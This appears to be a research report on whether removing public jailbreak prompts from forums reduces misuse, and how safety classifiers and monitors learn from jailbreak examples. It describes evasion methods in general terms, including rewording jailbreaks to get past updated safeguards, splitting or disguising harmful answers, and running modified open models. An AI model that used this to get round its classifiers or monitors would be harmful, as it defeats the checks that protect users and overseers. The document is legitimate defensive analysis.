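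These rules took full effect in October 2025. A separate part of the article gives qualifying researchers, including some who are not at universities, access to data already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

A researcher might use Article 40 to find out how many people saw a jailbreak on X before the company removed it, or whether removal slowed its spread. The researcher would need to connect jailbreaks to a systemic risk, which should be easier for prompts that produce illegal images than for those that produce insults. The article is much less useful for testing AI models. It doesn't require a developer to hand over reports from its bounty programme, and a forum or dataset host that the Commission hasn't designated can refuse a request.

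## Whether removal keeps jailbreaks from being used

Deleting a jailbreak prevents misuse only if someone who would have used it ends up without a harmful output. Suppose a forum deletes the proofreader story that makes the library's chatbot give away endings. A reader who still wants an ending can look for another copy, follow the forum's members to wherever they now meet, or find a chatbot that gives away endings without a jailbreak. And if the library has already retrained its chatbot so that the story no longer works, deleting the story makes no difference. Removal matters most when there are few copies, the members don't regroup, the jailbreak still works and there is no easy substitute. There is some evidence on each condition, though most of it comes from studies that were not about removing jailbreaks.

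### How many copies a removal can reach

The most detailed data on how jailbreaks spread come from Shen and colleagues, who found 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year. None of the 14 sources supplied most of the jailbreaks. The largest, the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, supplied 405, and r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied 225. If Reddit had closed that forum at the end of 2023, it would have taken down 16% of the collection.

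Suspending the most active posters would not have achieved much more. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, about 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, but together they posted less than a fifth of the total, an average of nine each. The most prolific user, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days and adapted them to new models as they came out.

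Users also changed platforms voluntarily. Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks each month until August 2023, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to sites where users could package a jailbreak with a model, so that visitors didn't have to copy the text. A host may therefore be removing jailbreaks from a platform that users are already leaving.

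Most jailbreaks disappeared on their own. The team sorted them by wording into 131 families, and about 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. These small families lasted 42 days on average and reached two sources. The 11 largest lasted 208 days on average and reached seven, so the most popular jailbreaks were the hardest to remove completely. Removing only those would still have left many that worked. In tests on an early version of GPT-3.5, jailbreaks from the large families succeeded in 68.5% of attempts, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the small families.

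Five jailbreaks succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. This shows how long an effective jailbreak could stay available in 2023, but not that removal fails, because the study doesn't report whether any host had tried to take that jailbreak down.

One family of jailbreaks spread unusually slowly. It took 109 days to get from Discord to the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, whereas jailbreaks typically reached the websites 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. The people sharing it had asked others to keep it off public sites to avoid detection. This secrecy kept it from the wider public for months, but also from anyone who might have reported it.

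*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) monitored Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and several security forums. Its software checked for new posts every hour, searched them for 127 terms connected with attacks, and passed likely matches to a language model to judge their relevance. Between January and May 2025 it found 352 candidates, of which 198 remained after the team discarded unreadable files and near-duplicates. Of these, 85 (42.9%) came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from security forums.

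Gasmi and colleagues say the Discord prompts were first seen on Discord. But they didn't track prompts over time, so some may have appeared elsewhere earlier. The percentages also depend on where the team looked. It covered only public forums in English, and the three subreddits it names don't include r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Still, more than two-thirds of the prompts in this sample came from outside Reddit, seven months before Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

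The team then altered each prompt in 71 ways and sent the results to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced a harmful output. The rate was 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, and ranged from 0.6% to 4.1% across models. These averages understate what a patient attacker could do, because some alterations may spoil a working prompt and an attacker needs only one success. The paper also reports success rates of 11% and 17% for groups of prompts in a smaller set of tests, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2%. Its figures on where the prompts came from are more useful here than its success rates.

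### Where people go after a ban

On the day Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, PiunikaWeb reported that displaced users were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no figures and named no servers. Nobody appears to have traced the forum's members since.

People still discuss jailbreaking on Reddit. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) reports that another subreddit, about jailbreaking Claude, gets 37,000 visitors and 148 contributions a week. Some of these people may have come from the banned forum, but the figures don't establish that. They also don't establish whether the audience has shrunk, because the 229,000 reported for r/ChatGPTJailbreak counted users, not weekly visitors.

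IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes an investigation by Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. The investigation found that jailbreakers discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them on X, although the report's author, Ryan Aliapoulios, says his view of X's role is more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. People who already use several of these platforms can carry on if they lose one, but someone who has never jailbroken a model may not know of another.

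Researchers have studied earlier Reddit bans, mostly of hateful or extremist forums, much more closely. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined two communities that set up their own websites. Supporters of Donald Trump left r/The_Donald after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of a partner, left after Reddit banned it in November 2017. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

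| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts posting on Reddit before the move | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| Accounts posting on the new site after it | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts and comments after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| Estimated immediate drop in daily posts, as a share of the earlier average | 55% | 73% |

Both communities lost more than half their active members, and fewer newcomers joined. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the bans substantially reduced activity, but the totals in their data suggest that much of it came back. Total posts fell by only about 10% for r/The_Donald and rose by about 15% for r/Incels. Their estimated drops are much larger because they measure the sudden change at the time of the move, before any recovery. The team thinks the killing of George Floyd and the protests that followed may explain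 some of r/The_Donald's later growth.

The people who moved had already been unusually active. The team matched some of them by username, and those from r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit, compared with 37 for the forum as a whole. Matched users in both communities posted less after the move. Many occasional members did not move, so the group that remained was smaller and more committed.

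Other studies support this. According to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023), bans shrank communities that moved from Reddit to Voat, a rival site, and made them less active. But a small group of dedicated users did much to build up a new conspiracy forum there, and members kept talking to the same people as before. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) summarises earlier research in which bans reduced activity and especially the number of newcomers joining, though some groups re-formed on sites with laxer rules.

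Some people stop taking part when their community is banned. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites a study of Reddit's 2015 bans in which about 20% of profiles, on average, became inactive. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that some users of two banned forums hostile to women turned up in a forum for people trying to leave such movements. A community that runs its own website can be harder to disrupt because, as *No Easy Way Out* (2023) points out, the administrator controls the content and can easily back it up and restore it.

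These studies are only indirect evidence of what happened to r/ChatGPTJailbreak. People join a political forum partly for the company, so it loses much of its appeal when half the members leave, but a jailbreak works just as well with fewer readers. If ten members of a forum of thousands move to Discord and one of them has saved the best templates, the new group has nearly everything an attacker would want. A ban could therefore halve activity with almost no effect on the supply of working jailbreaks.

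A smaller audience may still reduce jailbreak use, because fewer newcomers come across a template by chance and a small forum has fewer people to test and improve new ones. But the studies of earlier bans counted posts and members, so they can't show how many people would have gone on to use a jailbreak.

### Fixing the model compared with removing posts

Shen and colleagues also tested the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5. They used 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest families and 129 from the smaller ones.

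| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success rate, large families | Most successful jailbreak in the large families | Average success rate, smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The June version was hardly any safer than the March one, but on the November version about 71% of the 55 jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The model also refused harmless questions, such as simple sums, when the team put them inside jailbreaks that no longer worked. The team therefore suspects OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised jailbreaks, whatever the user asked for.

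The safeguard was less effective against new wording. When the team used software to reword the jailbreaks, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the highest rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Beating the original version's success rate usually took fewer than ten tries. Three jailbreaks from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

The November update weakened most of these jailbreaks everywhere at once, including copies on private Discord servers that no moderator would have found. Removing posts can't do that. A forum that deleted all 55 jailbreaks in December 2023 would mostly have deleted text that no longer worked on the latest version of GPT-3.5. This is a strong reason to prioritize fixing models, at least those that a developer can update centrally.

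But the study only tested different versions of the model, so it doesn't compare fixing with removal directly. The results also show a period in which removal could have been useful. The jailbreaks still worked in June, three months after the first version tested, and an effective fix came by November at the latest. Before that fix, the model's own safeguards would probably not have stopped someone who found a copy. Removal can help most before a fix, which is also when Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to keep their prompts confidential.

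The results for reworded jailbreaks suggest that old copies help some people more than others. Someone who pastes in an outdated template may give up after a refusal, but a person willing to reword it ten times has a fair chance of success. Even a template that has stopped working saves that person effort.

A study of real conversations also suggests that developers have made progress while jailbreaks remained available. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that people's jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Users' strategies stayed much the same over time, while models gave fewer toxic replies. The paper concludes that defences are improving faster than attacks, although a reply can be dangerous without being toxic.

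These results cover models and users from 2025 or earlier, and the GPT-3.5 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Updating a current model could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Other ways to get a harmful output

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own or rented computers. Some people modify these models so that they no longer refuse requests, which makes jailbreaks unnecessary. In 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, investigated this practice. According to The Insider's report on their findings, people had used freely available software to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded over 13 million times in total. Both figures come from the software's creator. Financial Times journalists modified a Meta model in under ten minutes, and it then answered questions that the original had refused.

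ThreatDown (2026), the business security arm of the software company Malwarebytes, counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose labels implied that they had no safeguards. It reported that they were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. These figures rely on the uploaders' own labels, and one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly, so they don't measure how many people use the models. But they show that the models are easy to find on a mainstream site. Deleting jailbreaks for ChatGPT doesn't limit access to these models.

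Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. The Insider puts the gap at 6 to 12 months. A report by the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimates it at 5 to 13 months for hacking-related tasks, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. An open model is therefore a good substitute for someone who wants a phishing email, which older models can write well, but a poor one for someone who needs an ability that only the newest closed models have. Jailbreaks that unlock such abilities are still valuable, and so is limiting their spread, but perhaps only until open models catch up.

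Other people pay for a service that supplies the jailbreak. In August 2026 ThreatDown examined one called Kriminal, which advertises an AI that answers everything. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that it runs on Grok, that paid access starts at $12.99 a month and that the site appears in Google's search results. Google's threat analysts describe a similar service that claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. According to SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*, most products sold as criminal AI are jailbroken mainstream models, resold access to ordinary ones, or offers with no actual product.

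Customers of such a service never see the template, so removing public copies doesn't affect them directly. It could affect a seller who depends on public forums for new jailbreaks, but it's unclear from the reports where sellers get them. Fixing the model is a bigger threat to this business, and one seller has used that as a selling point. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes a service that its seller advertised as an alternative to jailbreaking. Sophos, the security firm that found the advertisement, notes that jailbreaks stop working once a developer patches them, while a model that never had safeguards gives the seller a product that lasts longer. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that the advertised model is based on an open one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

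Some services resell access to models without jailbreaking them. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that passed its 881 users' prompts to Anthropic's models at a discount, using accounts with free credit. Its customers could avoid giving Anthropic their names but would still have needed a jailbreak to get past the models' refusals.

Many customers for criminal AI are beginners. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) quotes Oleg Skulkin, of the security firm BI.ZONE, who says that a ready-made service saves them from having to get past a model's safeguards or run a model themselves. Removal might be expected to stop these beginners, but it won't if they can pay for such a service instead, which Skulkin says usually costs $20 to $50 a month.

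But some buyers get very little for their money. Positive Technologies and ITMO examined the leaked code of one service with more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. It ran on an ordinary open model with instructions to pretend it had no restrictions, and mostly repeated public articles on computer security. Its advertised ability to write viruses that change their own code was made up. A beginner who can't find a free jailbreak might well end up with a product like this, in which case removal would have prevented some harm even though the beginner found a substitute.

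Criminals are still interested in jailbreaks. Bitsight, a security company, monitored 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI topic there and that mentions of it rose by about three-quarters. The more skilled members were increasingly turning to open models, which they could run without a company checking their requests or banning their accounts. The increase in mentions of jailbreaking began within two months of Reddit's ban, but discussion of AI on these forums rose by 45% overall, so the increase is not evidence that the ban drove people underground.

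### Determined and casual users

Very little evidence supports the claim that removal stops determined users. Someone willing to spend a few evenings can join a Discord server, reword an old template, download an open model or pay for a service. The operatives who trained Boko Haram commanders to jailbreak models did so in person. No study has followed determined users after a removal, so the evidence is indirect, but nearly all of it suggests that removal doesn't stop them. The main exception is someone who needs the newest closed model and a jailbreak that few people know. Keeping that jailbreak off the web could delay them, although removal is irrelevant if the jailbreak was never public.

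It is more plausible that removal deters casual users. Many forum members don't follow a community when it moves, and fewer newcomers find it. An outdated template also fails more often for people who don't reword it. But this is an inference from political forums and tests on models, and no one has shown that people stopped jailbreaking because a forum closed.

Deterring casual users may not prevent much harm either. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of ordinary chatbot users, 228 people said they had tried to jailbreak one. Their main reasons were to explore its limits, to amuse themselves or to get information it had refused to give. People with serious criminal plans are unlikely to admit them in a survey, so these answers can't show how rare such people are. But if most casual users are curious rather than malicious,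 deterring them could reduce jailbreaking a lot and misuse only a little.

Nobody appears to have measured whether removing jailbreaks from the web affects their use, so the evidence doesn't show that removal has no effect. Counting the copies left online wouldn't settle the matter, since the number of copies doesn't indicate how many people read them.

Developers are in the best position to find out whether removal reduces use. OpenAI, for example, could count how often people entered templates from r/ChatGPTJailbreak into ChatGPT in the weeks before and after the subreddit's ban on 18 December 2025, choosing templates that had circulated mainly there. It could do the same for templates that had circulated mainly elsewhere. If use of the first group fell much more sharply, the ban probably had an effect. OpenAI would also have to check for reworded versions and for users who had switched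 to new jailbreaks. It couldn't see how many people had moved to an open model on their own computers.

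## Whether defences depend on public examples

Large developers can train defences on the jailbreaks in their own traffic, but university laboratories and small companies lack a similar source. When hosts remove public jailbreaks, how much these smaller defenders lose depends on how many examples a defence needs and where else they can get them.

### How a safety classifier learns and why it ages

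A safety classifier gives each prompt a score. Training on labelled examples adjusts the classifier until jailbreaks tend to score high and harmless prompts low. Engineers then choose a threshold, and the classifier blocks any prompt that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless prompts.

A classifier can learn any feature that separates jailbreaks from other prompts, including superficial ones. If the library trains one on 200 jailbreaks that all involve proofreaders, the classifier may learn to block stories about proofreaders and miss a jailbreak about a translator. Real jailbreaks share stock wording too. When Piet and colleagues searched their sources for a few phrases that recur in popular templates, they found 318 likely universal jailbreaks, of which 223 proved genuine.

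Over time, the prompts a classifier receives diverge from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Developers train their models against known jailbreaks, so people look for new ones. Harmless prompts also change as people find new uses for chatbots, which can raise the false positive rate.

A classifier can do badly on unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, on 100 plainly worded requests and 300 jailbreaks of three types it had not seen in training. Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three jailbreak types. The test was small and was meant to show the need for the paper's own method, a classifier that keeps updating.

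Developers can retrain a small classifier every week to protect a language model that they update less often. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the newest jailbreaks.

### A detector's performance over ten months

Piet and colleagues measured this ageing with their dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, covering February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, and Piet's team confirmed each one by hand. The team simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten a day from 76 templates found in archived copies of JailbreakChat. They assumed that half of users choose templates by total votes and half by how fast the templates are gaining votes. The harmless prompts came from WildChat.

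The team then trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

One remedy is to have people label every new prompt and retrain the detector each week, but this costs too much on a large service. The team tried the cheaper method of having the detector label the prompts itself. Each week, they added the newly labelled prompts to the training data, treating the labels as correct, and trained a new detector for the following week. Over the whole period, this cut the false negative rate from 4% to 0.3% at the same false positive rate, and using human labels for every prompt did no better.

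Self-labelling works when new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the current detector to recognise most of them. The next detector learns the new wording from the jailbreaks the current one recognises, and can then recognise jailbreaks that differ a little more from the originals.

If a chatbot receives one million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks, a detector with a false negative rate of 4% misses 40 jailbreaks, and one with a rate of 0.3% misses 3. Each detector also flags about 1,000 harmless prompts, so roughly half of the prompts it flags are harmless.

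Self-labelling could work poorly when jailbreaks are rare. About one prompt in six in the team's dataset is a jailbreak, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% mislabels only about 20 harmless prompts, compared with thousands of real jailbreaks. In the million-prompt example, where jailbreaks are much rarer, about half of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. The study doesn't show whether self-labelling still works with so many errors.

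The method also needs enough labelled data at the start. The following table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Labelled data at the start | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One month | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With one week of labelled data and monthly retraining, the self-labelling detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks, almost as many as a detector that the team never retrained. To save computing costs, the team also tried retraining only on the half of the data where the detector's confidence was lowest, but this worked slightly worse than no retraining.

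Self-labelling therefore removes most of the need for human labels, but a defender still needs a good stock of labelled jailbreaks to start with and a steady supply of new jailbreaks afterwards. In this study both came from public sources, though a large developer could collect them from its own traffic.

Self-labelling fails when a new kind of jailbreak looks nothing like the old ones. The team tested its detector on two types of computer-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Among attacks that produced harmful outputs, it caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other.

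For such cases the team designed a second method, active monitoring, which classifies a prompt by its effects instead of its wording. When a model's answer looks harmful, software separates the template from the payload and tries the template with ten other forbidden requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the software counts the template as a jailbreak. This method caught 51% and 79% of the same computer-generated attacks, without labelled training data.

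Active monitoring was less accurate than the self-labelling detector on the main dataset. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful outputs and 18.5% of all attempts, while the detector missed 0.2% of all attempts. In the million-prompt example, that rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add the real ones to the detector's training data.

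The study covers only universal jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and that fit in a single message. It also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. This assumption probably inflates the results most, because someone who can see which prompts get through can keep rewording a jailbreak until it works.

The simulation may also make jailbreaks seem to change more slowly than they really do, because real users edit templates as well as copying them. In the simulation, each of the 76 templates appears about 40 times on average with only the payload changed, so the detector's input often repeats earlier text.

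### How few examples can be enough

A developer may need only one example of a new type of jailbreak to block most others of that type. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six attack strategies and three models, from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, each protected by a classifier that screened prompts. They took one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it with different payloads. They then retrained the classifier on these imitations and harmless prompts.

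On average, this reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It also reduced the success rate of altered versions, which the defence had not seen, by 93.6%. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. The average attack success rate across both sets was 12% with the original examples alone and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the imitations reduced the attack success rate by about 40%. The training method also mattered. The team also had a language model write text patterns to block, which worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on altered versions.

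These results weaken the claim that defenders need large public collections. In this test, six prompts provided most of the benefit that thousands might have, and it made no difference whether the six came from a forum or a private report.

However, the altered versions were still variations on the six strategies, so the study doesn't show that a defence can block a completely new strategy. The developer also has to notice the first example. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful output after the model has produced it, and they suggest reporting programmes as another way to learn of new jailbreaks. Developers can also find jailbreaks in public posts, so a developer that watches forums might learn of some attacks later if forum members moved to private servers.

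Rapid response is also a poor defence when one harmful output can do serious damage, because the fix comes after the first successful attack. It works better against misuse that takes many exchanges with a model, since the developer may be able to block the jailbreak partway through.

Later work has tried to make new attacks easier to notice. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, watch a stream of attack prompts for signs that the attacker is using an unfamiliar method. The defender first saves examples of each known method. For each new prompt, software then compares the internal state of the protected model with its usual state under each known method, and calculates

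*p* = (1 + *m*) / (1 + *n*),

where *n* is the number of saved examples of that method and *m* is the number that are at least as unusual for the method as the new prompt. If the defender has 99 examples and none is as unusual, *p* is 1/100, which is evidence that the prompt comes from a different method.

One prompt can look strange by chance, so the monitor averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts for each known method. It then takes the lowest average, which belongs to the method that best fits the prompts. If the lowest average is above a threshold three times in a row, the monitor raises an alarm and sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review.

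In tests this monitor detected 45.8% of unfamiliar methods, while a version that used the whole history of the stream detected 64.8%. When added to existing defences, either version flagged a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded, before the model answered.

Saved examples still matter because the lowest possible value of *p* is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of saved examples of a method. A defender with only nine examples can never get a value below 0.1, however strange the new prompt is. The monitor also needs access to the model's internal state and a stream of attacks that something else has already separated from ordinary prompts. A small company with an open model can read its internal state but may not receive enough attacks.

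### Classifiers trained on generated attacks

Some developers now train classifiers mostly on text that models generate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic does this. The company writes a list of forbidden and permitted subjects, which it calls a constitution. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers on these subjects, and software varies them by translating or paraphrasing them or applying known jailbreak techniques. For the first version, the team also gave a model descriptions of known techniques and had it write new attacks. Anthropic got more harmless examples from contractors instead of using its customers' conversations.

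Improved classifiers for questions about chemical weapons blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, while the model without them blocked 14%. The attempts used techniques that the team had left out of the classifiers' training data. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first version, with payments of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model gave, and the successful attacks did not include well-known universal jailbreaks. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

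The classifiers still depend on public research in smaller ways. The attack-writing model worked from descriptions of known techniques, the automated test drew partly on published jailbreaks, and the team used WildChat to help set its thresholds. The improved version did not use the attack-writing model, because some of the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the forbidden subjects. Much of what Anthropic took from public sources was description or ordinary conversation, so hosts could leave that material up while removing working templates.

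*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first classifiers, which were trained on generated attacks, were still vulnerable to two types of attack. One spread harmful information across a longer text, and the other made the model disguise its answer. Anthropic found these weaknesses by having people attack the system, so it didn't need published jailbreaks to discover them.

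Its new system reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it. A check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. At the older rate, they would have found three or four. This suggests an improvement, but the numbers are too small to estimate its size. Expert testers also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

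All these figures come from Anthropic's own staff, and the classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction. Within that area, however, the figures are good evidence that a large developer can build a strong defence without a public archive of templates. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 order also followed a private report.

Smaller companies could copy part of this approach by using an open model without refusals to write attacks. They would find it harder to check whether the resulting classifier works. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties in its first testing programme, and a company that can't afford testers may have to use public jailbreaks instead.

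### Who can see attacks

When someone tries a jailbreak on a popular chatbot, the chatbot's developer receives the prompt, even if people have shared it only on private servers. The developer still has to find it among ordinary prompts, but loses little when public templates are removed, apart from some early warnings.

Academics rarely have this kind of access. Piet and colleagues say that testing a detector on developers' own traffic would be most accurate, but privacy restrictions prevent this. Public logs of ordinary conversations are a poor substitute because they contain few jailbreaks. The team found 54 jailbreaks in its sample of about 19,700 WildChat prompts, though it may have missed some because it read only the 1,200 prompts that drew a toxic answer from a test model.

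A small company can see its own traffic but may not have much. If the library's chatbot receives 1,000 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the library will see about one jailbreak a day. Piet and colleagues' dataset has at least ten a day, but one week of labelled data was still too little for self-labelling to work well. The library would need more than two months to collect as many jailbreaks as that week contained, and some might be out of date by then.

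People who run open models can download a ready-made detector, but it may not suit the attacks they face. Piet and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a popular detector from Meta, and found that it missed 13.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. Their own detector missed 2.0%, even when they trained it on the first month of data and never updated it. The comparison favours their detector because it was trained on data from the same sources as the test, but the gap also shows how much relevant examples can help.

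A detector matters to people who run an open model for others, such as a school that offers one to its pupils. They depend on whoever maintains the detector, so removing public jailbreaks could affect them if the maintainer relies on public examples. A detector can't stop someone who wants harmful outputs from their own copy of an open model, since they can leave the detector off.

### What sharing among companies offers outsiders

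Companies could make up for some of these differences by sharing the jailbreaks they find. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement could protect many people who use its members' chatbots, though outsiders can't tell how often members use it. It does much less for a school that runs an open model, unless a member uses what it learns to improve a detector that anyone can download.

If one example of each strategy is enough to train a classifier, as in Peng and colleagues' test, the Forum could send a smaller company only a few prompts. A description might sometimes be enough, since Sharma and colleagues used descriptions to generate attacks. But the company would need the skill to turn the prompts or descriptions into training data, and each additional person who receives a working template might leak it.

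A large developer could avoid sending out templates by releasing an up-to-date classifier instead. This would help companies that can't train their own, but attackers could download it too and reword their jailbreaks in private until one got through. A classifier that runs only on the developer's servers would be harder to attack this way, because the developer could watch for repeated attempts and close accounts. The school would then have to send its pupils' prompts to an outside company, and it may have chosen an open model to avoid doing that.

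## What researchers lose when examples disappear

Researchers often still have the text of deleted jailbreaks, because earlier studies copied many of them. They have more trouble replacing the information around the text, such as when someone posted it, how other users rated it and which models it worked on. Several teams have tried to repeat published attacks or rebuild old collections, and their difficulties suggest some of what researchers need. But none of these teams compared research before and after a platform removed material, so their evidence about the effects of removal is indirect.

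### What survives of two closed sources

Two of the 14 sources that Shen and colleagues used in 2023 have since closed. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied 225 of their 1,405 jailbreaks and the website JailbreakChat supplied 79, which together make up 21.6% of the collection.

Moderation explains only part of this loss. Reddit banned the forum, which accounts for 16.0% of the collection. JailbreakChat, which accounts for the other 5.6%, seems to have fallen into disuse. It added no prompts after May 2023, and its owner later stopped maintaining it.

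The texts should still be in the dataset that Shen's team put on GitHub, although Piet and colleagues found only 50 prompts from JailbreakChat there, not 79. The original posts matter more to someone who wants to check the sample. Shen's team collected 1,602 posts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak and extracted 225 jailbreaks from them. Software picked out prompts that followed a standard layout, such as a table, and two members of the team reviewed each one. Later, three people labelled 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts from the whole collection and agreed almost perfectly.

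That check shows that the labels are reliable, but not how many jailbreaks the software missed because of an unusual layout. To find out, a reader would need the rest of the 1,602 posts and, because the forum has closed, would have to look for them in an archive.

The dataset's Reddit posts also stop in November 2023, when r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 users. Reddit closed the forum two years later, when it had over 229,000. Anyone studying how the forum's jailbreaks changed in 2024 and 2025 needs a different source.

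Some material was hard to check even before anyone removed it. Of the jailbreaks in the collection, 469, or a third, came from the six Discord servers. Even if a server is still running, a reader without an invitation can't see what the team took from it or left out.

Researchers could once recover Reddit posts more easily through Pushshift, an independent archive that copied them in bulk and let anyone search or download them. In spring 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift's access, and later let it return only as a tool for moderators. Shen's team used Pushshift for posts up to March 2023, then had to switch to Arctic Shift, another independent archive, but was able to continue its work.

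An archive can save only what it copies before a ban, and a copy made soon after someone posts a prompt will lack most of the votes and comments. Researchers could have used those comments to learn when a jailbreak stopped working, and on which model. Later copies are less likely now that Reddit has blocked public archive services from its pages.

### A study that depended on archived pages

JailbreakChat's closure did less damage than it could have, because the Internet Archive had saved copies of the site. Piet and colleagues downloaded 188 copies from 26 February to 27 December 2023, each showing how many upvotes and downvotes every template had at the time. The team discarded templates that had no blank for a payload or needed several messages, and used the remaining 76.

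Some days had several copies and others had none, so the team assumed that votes rose or fell steadily between one copy and the next. If upvotes for the proofreader template from the library example exceeded downvotes by 100 in a copy from 1 June and by 160 in the next copy, from 7 June, the estimate for 4 June would be 130. But the whole increase of 60 might have come on 6 June, and the team could not know that without another copy from between those dates.

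The team used these estimates to simulate users' choices. In the half of the simulation that went by total votes, the probability of choosing template *i* was

*v*ᵢ / (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₘ),

where *v*ᵢ is the template's upvotes minus its downvotes, *m* is the number of templates on the site, and any negative total counts as zero. If the proofreader template has 130 votes and all the others have 870 between them, a simulated user chooses it 13% of the time. The other half used the same formula with the speed at which each total was rising.

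Most of the jailbreaks in the dataset came from this simulation. Without the archived copies, the team could have found many of the templates in Shen's collection, but could not have learned when each became popular. It could still have trained a detector, but it would have had only about 900 dated jailbreaks to measure how the detector's performance declined over ten months.

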